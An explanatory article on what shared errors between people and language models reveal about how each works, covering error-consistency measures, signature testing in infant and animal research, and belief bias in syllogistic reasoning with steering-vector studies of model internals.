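# Human-like errors in language models as evidence about how they work

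## What a shared error is and how a match is measured

Large language models, the computer programs that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make many mistakes that people also make. One example is this faulty argument: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers.

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the premises allow roses to be some other thing that needs water. The fault is easier to see if "dogs" replaces "roses", since the argument then concludes that dogs are flowers. The two versions have the same logical form and differ only in how believable their conclusions are. Belief bias is the tendency to accept arguments because their conclusions are believable, and experimenters have found it in both people and language models. It is one example of a shared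 error, which is a departure from the correct or neutral response that people and a language model both show under the same conditions.

People infer a process from mistakes mostly because right answers reveal little about how someone reached them. Someone who rejects the dog argument may have checked its form, or may just have noticed that dogs are not flowers. Someone who rejects the dog argument but accepts the rose argument must have used knowledge of roses and dogs, since a check of the form alone would treat the two alike. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that there is one way to be right and many ways to be wrong. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on a 2025 conference lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell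 urged AI researchers to study errors too, so that if a model scores 88% on a test, they look hard at the other 12%.

An error can be a clue to the process that produced it, but the same error in people and in a model is weaker evidence of a shared process than it seems. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the errors match and on what else could have produced them.

### What a language model computes

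A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build up an answer. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic of how tokens can cause errors. Common numbers such as 100 and 99 reach the model as single tokens, so it can fail a sum like 100100100 + 999999 because of how the software splits the digits. The model's accuracy rises a great deal when researchers reduce this problem.

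Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a base model as an approximation to the distribution of its training text, and attributes some errors to the fitting itself. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers add that tendency through further training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups under the name post-training. They train the model on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that software can verify. A model trained this way to follow requests is an instruction-tuned model.

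A reasoning model has had additional training to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then defended it line by line. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the correct answer, a coffee bean.

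What a shared error can show depends on the kind of model, so a result for one kind may not hold for another. A base model is closest to the text that people wrote. Post-training may remove a human-like error or introduce one, and a chain of thought may let a model correct its first guess.

Researchers often look at a model's probabilities rather than its answers. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. Suppose that after "She poured the tea into the", a model assigns "cup" a probability of 1/4 and "piano" 1/1024. In base 2, the surprisal of "cup" is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits and that of "piano" is −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The surprisals of successive words add up to the surprisal of the whole phrase, so an experimenter can compare two endings of a sentence without asking the model a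 question.

### Looking inside a model

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal state. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that weigh which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and carry information over from them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying such components, describes an attention head as reading from earlier positions and writing to the current one.

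Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state on one input with the corresponding part from another input, to see how that part affects the output. For example, one could run a model on the rose argument and the dog argument, then copy the state at a single layer from the dog run into the rose run. If the answer changes from "valid" to "invalid", that layer's state contains something that caused the two answers to differ. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, tests each layer in this way.

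Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher switches off a component, by setting its output to zero or an average value, and looks at what changes.

A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal state that researchers add or subtract to change the model's behaviour. A common way to compute the vector, v, is to take the average state on prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtract the average state on prompts that bring out its opposite. While the model runs, researchers replace a state z with z + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The method relies on the model encoding the behaviour as a roughly straight direction, and Zhang and colleagues warn of side effects where that direction overlaps with others.

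Nobody can probe or manipulate a person's internal representations as precisely as a model's. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a study of everyday reasoning in people and 46 models, say they could manipulate the models' representations but could not directly probe the human ones. The evidence about causes is therefore more direct for models than for people. Researchers have to rely mostly on behaviour for the human half of a comparison, so it matters a good deal how they measure a match in behaviour.

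### Four kinds of match

The least demanding match is an equal error rate. If people and a model both get 80% of a set of problems right, we can conclude little more than that they are equally good at those problems, because they may fail on quite different ones.

A model's scores can also move closer to people's while its mistakes remain a different type. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, asked people and models to repeat lists of digits. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while the models repeated lists of up to twenty perfectly. When the researchers told the models to act like people with limited memory, the models' scores moved somewhat closer to human ones. But 87% of the models' wrong lists had the right length, compared with 55% of people's, because the models tended to repeat the whole list with a digit or two changed in the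 middle.

An item-level match asks for more: the two must fail on the same questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic from the social sciences for this purpose, Cohen's kappa. It takes how often two systems agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, and corrects for how often they would agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

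Take two systems that are each right on 80 of 100 items. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Suppose the actual results are these:

| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A right | 72 | 8 |
| System A wrong | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 items, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. Here they share 12 failures, where chance would give about 4. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to reach that level of agreement.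 In this example, it would have to copy half.

Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ, as they now often do because models outscore people on many tasks. Suppose people are right on 70% of items and a model on 95%. Even if people also fail every item the model gets wrong, the two agree on only 75% of items. Chance agreement is again 0.68, so kappa cannot rise above 0.22. A low kappa may then reflect only the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, which removes the problem. They also found that kappa is noisy. Even with 400 items, a 95% confidence interval can span 0.2.

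Even so, kappa can show differences that accuracy does not. Geirhos and colleagues used it to compare people and image-recognition networks on altered pictures such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks agreed with one another even more than people did, but in two of three experiments the kappa between networks and people was close to zero.

Many studies of language models instead use a correlation to check whether the model does worse on items that fewer people get right. A correlation is unaffected by a constant gap in accuracy, which is convenient when a model outscores people, but Geirhos and colleagues rejected it as a measure of agreement itself.

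Two systems can fail the same item but give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that kappa counts this as agreement when it is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong. The choice of measure can change which model seems more human-like. When Tuli and colleagues compared two designs of image-recognition network, one was closer to people in which pictures it got wrong, and the other was closer in what it mistook them for.

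*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared language models' answers with students' answers to 3,202 exam questions, each with four options. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about half the time or slightly more, up to 59%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The match is above chance, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, perhaps to any system that half knows the subject. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, nearly all pairs choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. When a task has no fixed list of options, researchers have to sort the errors into types first, as *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) does for wrong answers to grid puzzles.

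The most demanding kind of match is one where the errors of people and model rise and fall together as an experimenter varies a condition. Studdiford and Lupyan asked questions about a person called Ali who turns around. A painting that was north of Ali before the turn is still north afterwards, and so is Milwaukee. People got 58% of such questions right for nearby things like paintings and 64% for distant ones like cities. Gemma-4-12b, a small model from Google, also had a stronger preference for the right answer when the things were distant. The difference is modest, but across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the model's preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

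A single shared error can have many causes. A shared pattern of difficulty is harder to get by accident, and research on infants and animals relies on such patterns, which it calls signatures. Still, a model can show one of the four kinds of match without showing another. Gemma-4-12b followed the human pattern more closely than any other model in the study but scored only 61% overall, against 71% for people, so it matched the gradation but not the rate.

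### Three readings of a shared error

Even a perfect match in behaviour doesn't show on its own that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always give the same output. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. A match in errors can be read in three ways, and different errors may call for different readings.

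On the shared-mechanism reading, people and models make the same error because they process the task in a similar way. Studdiford and Lupyan propose a version of this view in which both reason by matching patterns, so the full content of a problem cues the response, not just its abstract form. In the rose argument, the familiar fact that roses are flowers would then influence a person's judgement and a model's in much the same way.

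On the imitation reading, a model makes a human error because it learned the error from text people wrote, whatever its own process is. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a class of errors that fits this reading, in which models repeat widespread human misconceptions. A model might accept the rose argument because many people accept similar arguments in its training text.

According to the common-problem reading, different mechanisms produce the same error because they are adapted to the same problem or the same statistics. Believable conclusions are mostly true in ordinary life, so a system that relies on believability will do well most of the time but get the rose argument wrong. This applies to both brains and networks, whatever mechanism they use to judge believability.

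## How error patterns are used to study infants and animals

Psychologists who study infants and animals faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Their subjects cannot explain how they reached an answer, and several different processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*.

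A 1960s experiment on chimpanzees shows that a high score can be very misleading. The chimpanzees saw a sample and had to pick its match from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests revealed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose rather than the general idea of "the same". Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Position*, a paper on what AI researchers can learn from the study of animals.

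Taylor and colleagues distinguish success testing, which checks whether an animal can solve a problem, from signature testing, which examines the errors and biases it shows along the way. Errors are informative because processes that succeed on the same problems often fail on different ones. A chimpanzee that understood sameness should cope with samples it had never seen, while one with 17 rules should not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adds that some signatures rule out nearly every rival explanation and others only a few.

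A signature limit is a point or condition at which a particular process should fail. It helps distinguish that process from rivals, which would rarely fail exactly there.

### Infants choosing crackers

An infant could tell two crackers from one either with a general sense of quantity or by tracking individual objects. In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) worked out where each process should fail.

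If infants use a general sense of quantity, they represent each amount as a single rough magnitude. Their success then depends on the ratio between the two amounts, so 2 versus 4 should be as easy as 1 versus 2. If infants track objects instead, they keep a separate mental record, which psychologists call an object file, for each cracker. They can keep only about three files for each set, so they should fail whenever either set is larger than that, whatever the ratio.

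The experimenter sat on the floor facing an infant of 10 or 12 months and, as the infant watched, put crackers one at a time into two tall, opaque containers. The containers were too far apart for the infant to reach both, so the infant had to crawl to one of them. Each of the 124 infants did this only once, so none could learn from the result.

| Choice | A sense of quantity predicts | Object tracking predicts | Infants who chose more |
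|---|---|---|---|
| 1 versus 2 | success | success | 26 of 32 |
| 2 versus 3 | harder than 1 versus 2 | success | 26 of 32 |
| 3 versus 4 | harder still | failure | 13 of 28 |
| 2 versus 4 | same as 1 versus 2 | failure | 8 of 16 |
| 3 versus 6 | same as 1 versus 2 | failure | 6 of 16 |

The infants did well at 2 versus 3 but chose at random at 2 versus 4. This is very hard to explain if they were comparing rough quantities, because 2 and 4 differ by a larger ratio and should be easier to tell apart.

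The experimenters tested some more mundane explanations for the failures. When the crackers lay in full view on trays, 13 of 16 infants chose six over three, which suggests that six did appeal to them more. To test whether the longer presentations had bored the infants, the experimenters made a choice of 1 versus 2 take just as long, by lowering each cracker into the container, lifting it out and lowering it in again. Twelve of 16 infants still chose two. The infants did not seem to be counting, either, since 12 of 16 preferred one huge cracker to two small ones that had half its area in total.

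Feigenson and Carey (2005), in *On the limits of infants' quantification of small object arrays*, found a more extreme failure. Infants failed to choose 4 crackers over 1, though they did choose 4 over none. An infant who had kept track of just two of the four should have crawled towards them rather than towards the single cracker. When the number of crackers exceeds the limit, infants seem to lose track of the whole set, not just the extra crackers.

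However, the samples are small. In *“Catastrophic” set size limits on infants’ capacity to represent objects*, Wang and Kibbe (2024) point out that with 16 infants, 13 correct choices count as a success and 12 as a failure, so a single baby can decide the result. By that standard, the control for boredom narrowly failed. They found that the results for 1 versus 4 and 0 versus 4 did not differ significantly from each other. But when they pooled 22 experiments with 367 infants, the data favoured a true failure with four to six objects by about 10 to 1. The evidence that infants succeed with fewer than four was somewhat weaker, at about 7 to 1.

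A signature limit identifies the process that infants used in one task, but they may have others. Feigenson and colleagues note that infants can tell 8 dots from 16, which is far more than three object files can represent. They conclude that infants also have a sense of quantity but did not use it for the crackers.

### A disputed limit on tracking beliefs

Signature limits also play a large part in a debate about how infants track what other people believe. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for this. A fast, simple one already works in infants and records which objects a person has come across and where. A slower one develops later and represents beliefs in full.

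The fast system can predict what someone will do when they wrongly think a toy is still in the box where they last saw it. It should fail when the person is mistaken about someone's identity. Suppose Lois Lane watches Clark Kent walk into an office but doesn't know that he is Superman. A system that records only objects and places has a single entry for this man, so it would wrongly predict that Lois will look for Superman in the office.

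Low and Watts reported in 2013 that people's eye movements fit this limit. Children and adults looked ahead to the right place when a character was wrong about where an object was, but not when the character was wrong about which object it was. But Scott and Baillargeon had reported in 2009 that 18-month-olds do anticipate mistakes about identity, which should be impossible if they have only the fast system. Defenders of the two-system view reply that the infants could have passed that test without representing a mistake about identity. Because the two sides disagree about which tasks test the signature limit, results like these can't settle much between them.

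### Transitive inference and a simpler explanation

If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. This is a transitive inference. Researchers cannot explain an ordering to a pigeon, so they teach it through rewards. Allen (2006) describes a task with five items as the main laboratory method. The animal sees two items at a time and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then presents B and D together for the first time.

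The test uses B and D because A always earned a reward and E never did, so an animal could handle any pair containing A or E without knowing the order. B and D each earned a reward in one of their two pairs. An animal that prefers B therefore seems to have worked out that B beats D because B beats C and C beats D. According to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, researchers have tested many species on such tasks, and most pass, including primates, birds and insects.

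People and animals also make similar errors. Both do better on pairs whose items are further apart in the order (the distance effect) and on pairs that include an item from either end. A very simple learner shows the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that animals reason about the order as people do.

Give each item a value, starting at zero, and let the learner choose whichever item has the higher value, with some random error. Training aims at a lead of 100 points for the rewarded item in each pair. After each round of the four pairs, the learner works out how far each lead fell short. It adds half the shortfall to the rewarded item and takes half off the other:

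change = ½ × (100 − (value of rewarded item − value of unrewarded item))

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| After two rounds | 75 | 25 | 0 | −25 | −75 |

In the first round, every pair falls short by 100. B loses 50 points for its defeat by A and gains 50 for beating C, so it stays at zero. By the second round, A already leads B by 50, so B's defeat is partly expected and it loses only 25. B again gains 50 for beating C, which takes it to 25. D falls to −25 in the same way, since it loses 50 for its defeat by C and gains only 25 for beating E.

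The learner now prefers B to D, although it has never seen them together and has been rewarded equally often for each. B leads D by 50 but leads C by only 25, which produces a distance effect. A also leads B by 50, so the learner does better on A and B than on B and C, which is an end-item effect. The learner produces these results only by adjusting five numbers, without ever combining "B beats C" with "C beats D".

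The same thing happens in real neural networks. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on neighbouring pairs from a fixed order of seven images (*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*). The network did better than chance on pairs it had never seen, and showed the distance effect and the end-item effect. They argue that such learning tends towards the simplest solution, which is to give each item a single number, and numbers have a natural order.

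The main weakness of signature testing is that a pattern of errors identifies a process only if the rival processes predict something else, and researchers may not have thought of every rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a complaint that researchers can construct an associative explanation (one based on simple learned links) for any result after the fact. In this case, a single rule for updating values explains the preference for B, the distance effect and the end-item effect together. The common reply that an account never predicted anything if it needs a new rule for each new finding therefore doesn't apply here, though it has force in some debates about animals. Allen raises a better doubt about whether associative accounts still work outside the laboratory, for instance in monkey hierarchies with scores of members.

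### Telling learned values from reasoning

Researchers can distinguish the two processes by finding a condition in which each would produce different errors. Reasoning one step at a time from B to F takes more steps than reasoning from B to D, so there are more chances to make a mistake. Step-by-step reasoning therefore predicts a reversed distance effect, with worse performance on items that are further apart.

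Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both effects in the same people. Forty participants learned an order of seven items through feedback, and they compared these items better as the distance between them grew. They then saw new items along with statements comparing neighbouring items, and did worse and took longer as the distance grew. So people seem to use stored values to compare items in a familiar order, and to work through a new order step by step.

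Russin and colleagues found the same reversal in 15 of 18 language models. They asked the models about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and new ones, such as invented facts about who is taller than whom. Accuracy rose with distance for the familiar orders and fell with distance for the new ones. When the models wrote out a chain of thought, they also needed a longer one for greater distances in the new orders. The value learner above cannot produce this reversal, because its leads only grow with distance, so the pair of effects is much better evidence than the ordinary distance effect alone.

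Intervening on the brain can distinguish processes that produce the same behavior, even within one species. Research described on Drake University's *relational learning* page found that damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, impaired transitive choices only in pigeons that were not relying on reward values.

### Applying the methods to AI

Rane and colleagues draw five principles from animal research for testing language models. They say researchers should design controls as a hostile critic would, vary the materials, study what kinds of failure occur, separate claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism, and give the subject a fair chance to succeed.

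Rane and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a chain of comparisons and asked about pairs of items. It got 97% right when the items were animals in order of size, 92% when they were random strings, and 78% when the chain put the animals in the wrong order of size. They then ran a version closer to the animal experiments, in which GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and was told only whether its choice was correct. It learned each training pair within three to five trials, but scored 40%, roughly chance, on new pairs such as B and F.

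The scores are out of date, but the contrast is still instructive. A tester who ran only the version with animals in order of size would have wrongly credited GPT-4o with a general ability. The failure also resembles one that Geerts and colleagues saw in their small networks. When every problem used a new order, a network trained only on neighbouring pairs learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. This worked perfectly for neighbours but was useless for most other pairs.

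GPT-4o, however, did better at greater distances even with random strings, the reverse of what Russin and colleagues' work suggests. The direction of the effect evidently varies with the model, and perhaps with the wording of the task, so a distance effect in one model is weak evidence about how models in general handle a new order.

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz warn of two opposite mistakes, one of which is crediting a system with an ability it lacks. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unconscious cues from people. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst exposed this by showing that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or was out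 of sight.

The opposite mistake is to deny a system an ability that it has. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs failed to find a reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container. The container turned out to have distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with the sums that language models get wrong because of tokenisation, which is also a gap between competence and performance.

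Tokenisation is a particular danger for signature testing because it can produce what looks like a signature limit. A model might add numbers reliably up to a certain length and then fail abruptly. That resembles the infants' failure at four crackers, but the cause could be that the tokeniser splits longer numbers awkwardly. A tester can check by presenting the same sums with the digits grouped differently, just as the experimenters put the crackers in full view. If the limit moves, it comes from the input format and reveals little about how the model adds.

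Unlike infants and pigeons, language models may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception in language models, raises this problem for classic reasoning tasks, whose facts may appear in training data, so that a model might answer from memory. The problem is worse for signature testing, because published papers also describe the mistakes that people make. A model could in principle reproduce a distance effect because its training text reports one, which would support the imitation reading.

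Researchers have several partial defences against models using remembered facts or recognising the test. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* uses made-up names in a transitive inference task so that remembered facts don't help, although a model might still recognise the type of problem. *CheeseBench* (2026) turns published rodent experiments into tasks for language models and gives the models a numerical reward but no task-specific instructions, which makes the experiments harder to recognise.

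Training a network from scratch is a stronger defence, because researchers then know everything in its training data. The small networks of Geerts and colleagues were trained on no text about psychology, so they cannot have copied their distance effect from a description. Russin and colleagues also trained networks from scratch and found the ordinary effect for familiar items and the reversed effect for new ones, but they had first trained these networks to solve such problems in written steps. Their result shows that step-by-step reasoning produces the reversed effect without any imitation of human errors, but not that a network would reason that way without being trained to.

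## Belief bias in logical arguments

The argument that roses are flowers because flowers and roses both need water is a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the facts of the real world. Its conclusion is plausible, or believable, if it is true in the real world. An argument can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use these examples:

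| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk |
| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects |

A reasoner who used only logic would accept the arguments about robins and whales, while one who used only belief would accept those about robins and roses. So belief bias can cause errors only on arguments like those about whales and roses, where logic and belief disagree.

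### Belief bias in people

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983). People judged whether syllogisms were valid, and they accepted about 90% of the invalid ones with believable conclusions. They also rejected some valid syllogisms because the conclusions were unbelievable, but this effect was weaker.

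Content also matters in the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Most people choose D, but many more of them add the 3 than the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose the right pair in such puzzles, according to Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

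People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. Suppose the cards stand for customers in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people then correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logical form is the same.

The most influential explanation of these effects is dual-process theory. In this theory, a fast, intuitive process produces an answer based on what seems familiar or believable, and a slower, deliberate process can check and overrule that answer. If so, belief bias should get worse when people have to hurry, and Evans and Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that it does.

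### The first comparisons with language models

Lampinen and colleagues first posted their study in 2022 and published it in 2024, after adding human participants. The five models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, are long out of date. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave the same problems to people.

On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The models also tended to fail on the same syllogisms as people, even after the researchers accounted for believability. On much easier problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were mostly right, and the content had no detectable effect on accuracy.

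The researchers also compared how long people took to answer with the models' confidence, measured as the gap in log-probability between a model's top answer and its next choice. On the syllogisms and the easier problems, models were less confident when people took longer to answer, even after the researchers controlled for content and for whether the answer was right.

This match is harder to explain by imitation than a shared wrong answer is, because text seldom records how long anyone spent on a syllogism. Imitation is still possible, though, since people may disagree more about problems that take them longer, and a model could have learned this disagreement from text. The link was also weak for syllogisms, where it was barely statistically significant, and absent for the selection task.

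People and models also made different errors in the selection task. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models did this less often and were more likely to choose a card to which the rule did not apply, like the F in Wason's puzzle. That suggests a different process, but some models' errors looked more human under another scoring method.

### Errors that have nothing to do with belief

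People also make systematic errors on syllogisms whose content they have no beliefs about. If models make the same errors, their belief bias may be part of a wider similarity to people in how they handle syllogisms. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, using words with no obvious connection, such as "hunters", "analysts" and "swimmers".

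Each premise of a syllogism can take one of four forms: all, some, none, or some are not. Two premises therefore give 16 combinations, and the terms can appear in four orders, which makes 64 types. The researchers used 30 sets of words for each type, for a total of 1,920 problems. They gave these to four sizes of PaLM 2, all base models, and asked for a chain of thought. They compared the results with answers from 139 people in an earlier experiment, who had chosen from eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows".

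Only 27 of the 64 types of syllogism have a valid conclusion. People answered these correctly about 50% of the time, and the best model about 75%. The types that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that most people get wrong.

When the premises lead from artists to bakers and then from bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that start with artists and end with chemists, although the order of the terms makes no logical difference. All four models had the same preference, and theirs was somewhat stronger.

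The models also shared some very confident human mistakes. Suppose that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, which is wrong because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. The premises do imply that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, but people gave this answer only 3% of the time. When people get a syllogism wrong, their answers usually vary, but here nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer. The three clearest cases of this in people also stood out in the models.

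However, the models almost never answered "nothing follows", which is correct for the other 37 types. People avoid this answer too, but much less. The best model's 75% excludes these types. Since it got almost none of them right, its accuracy over all 64 types would be only about a third. The prompt was partly responsible, since Eisape and colleagues could get the models to give this answer by asking differently.

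These results only partly support the imitation reading. A model that simply copied people's judgements should not do much better than people on syllogisms that most people get wrong. Eisape and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 may have learned to reason more accurately from the computer code in its training data, but they did not test this.

### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of belief bias inside ten models. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and Google's Gemma 3 family. They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and asked the models to label each syllogism "valid" or "invalid".

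They defined the content effect by comparing valid arguments with valid ones and invalid with invalid:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid plausible − accuracy on valid implausible) + (accuracy on invalid implausible − accuracy on invalid plausible)]

A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that it decides every answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out any steps, its accuracies were:

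| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.00% | 60.92% |
| Invalid | 67.50% | 98.04% |

Its content effect was therefore ½ × [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ × (0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348. The effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 across the ten models.

The models also differ from people in a way that shows up in the four accuracies but not in the single score. People are usually better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is implausible. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in their participants and in three of their five models. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite pattern. With plausible conclusions, it accepted 100% of valid arguments and 19% of invalid ones, a gap of 81 points. With implausible conclusions, it accepted 29% and 7%, a gap of 22 points. Nine of the ten models had a larger gap with plausible conclusions,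 and the tenth had almost equal gaps. The human pattern does not appear in every study, but these models seem to share people's bias toward accepting plausible conclusions without sharing their tendency to judge validity better when the conclusion is implausible.

### How validity and plausibility overlap inside a model

To find out how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded its internal state just before it answered. They took the difference between its average states before "valid" and "invalid" answers to get a validity vector. They made a plausibility vector in the same way, from the model's judgements of whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true or false.

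Adding or subtracting the validity vector in the later layers could reverse nearly all of a model's judgements of validity, and the plausibility vector did the same for judgements of truth. Steering with either vector in the early layers had almost no effect.

The two vectors also pointed in similar directions. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the two models they examined most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. As controls, they made vectors for whether a request was harmless and for which of two categories was broader. Their similarity to the validity vector was only between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap isn't just a result of both tasks having two possible answers.

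The researchers then applied each vector to the other task, which they call cross-steering. Adding the plausibility vector while a model judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and the validity vector could change "false" to "true". Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where each vector reversed more than 75% of the answers on the other task. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an extra 0.1 of similarity between the two vectors was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

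This suggests that belief bias occurs because a plausible conclusion shifts the model's internal state in a direction partly aligned with the direction that represents validity, which makes the model more likely to answer "valid".

The vectors for "valid" and "true" might overlap because both contain a general tendency to approve, rather than because the model confuses validity with truth. Both are words of approval, and the vectors come from layers close to the output. The controls don't rule this out, since calling a request harmless or a category broader does not endorse a claim. A better control would be a task such as marking sums correct or incorrect.

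Other work on models' internals also suggests that belief interferes with a process that can handle logic. In 2025, Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced the attention heads involved in syllogisms. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper on an entry in a contest on content effects, they found a circuit that suppresses the term shared by the two premises and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. Other heads that carry beliefs about the world contaminate this circuit. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), on another entry, likewise describes the reasoning mechanism as independent of content but entangled with world knowledge.

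Dual-process theory also describes human belief bias as interference with logic. But it attributes belief and logic to two processes, which Bertolazzi and colleagues cite brain studies to link to different parts of the brain. In the models, judgements of truth and validity largely share one direction within a single network. Lampinen and colleagues argue that one network can produce both biased and logical answers without a second system. People and models therefore resemble each other more clearly in the general form of the bias than in how it arises.

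### Removing the bias by steering

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They took a model's average state while it judged validity, subtracted its average state while it judged plausibility, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single layer. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

Steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B only from 81.62% to 82.21%, but the model's mistakes no longer depended much on plausibility. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-14B, to 96.70%, but this may be a copying error. One of its tables gives the same figure for that model's accuracy with a chain of thought, while an appendix gives that accuracy as 98.47%.

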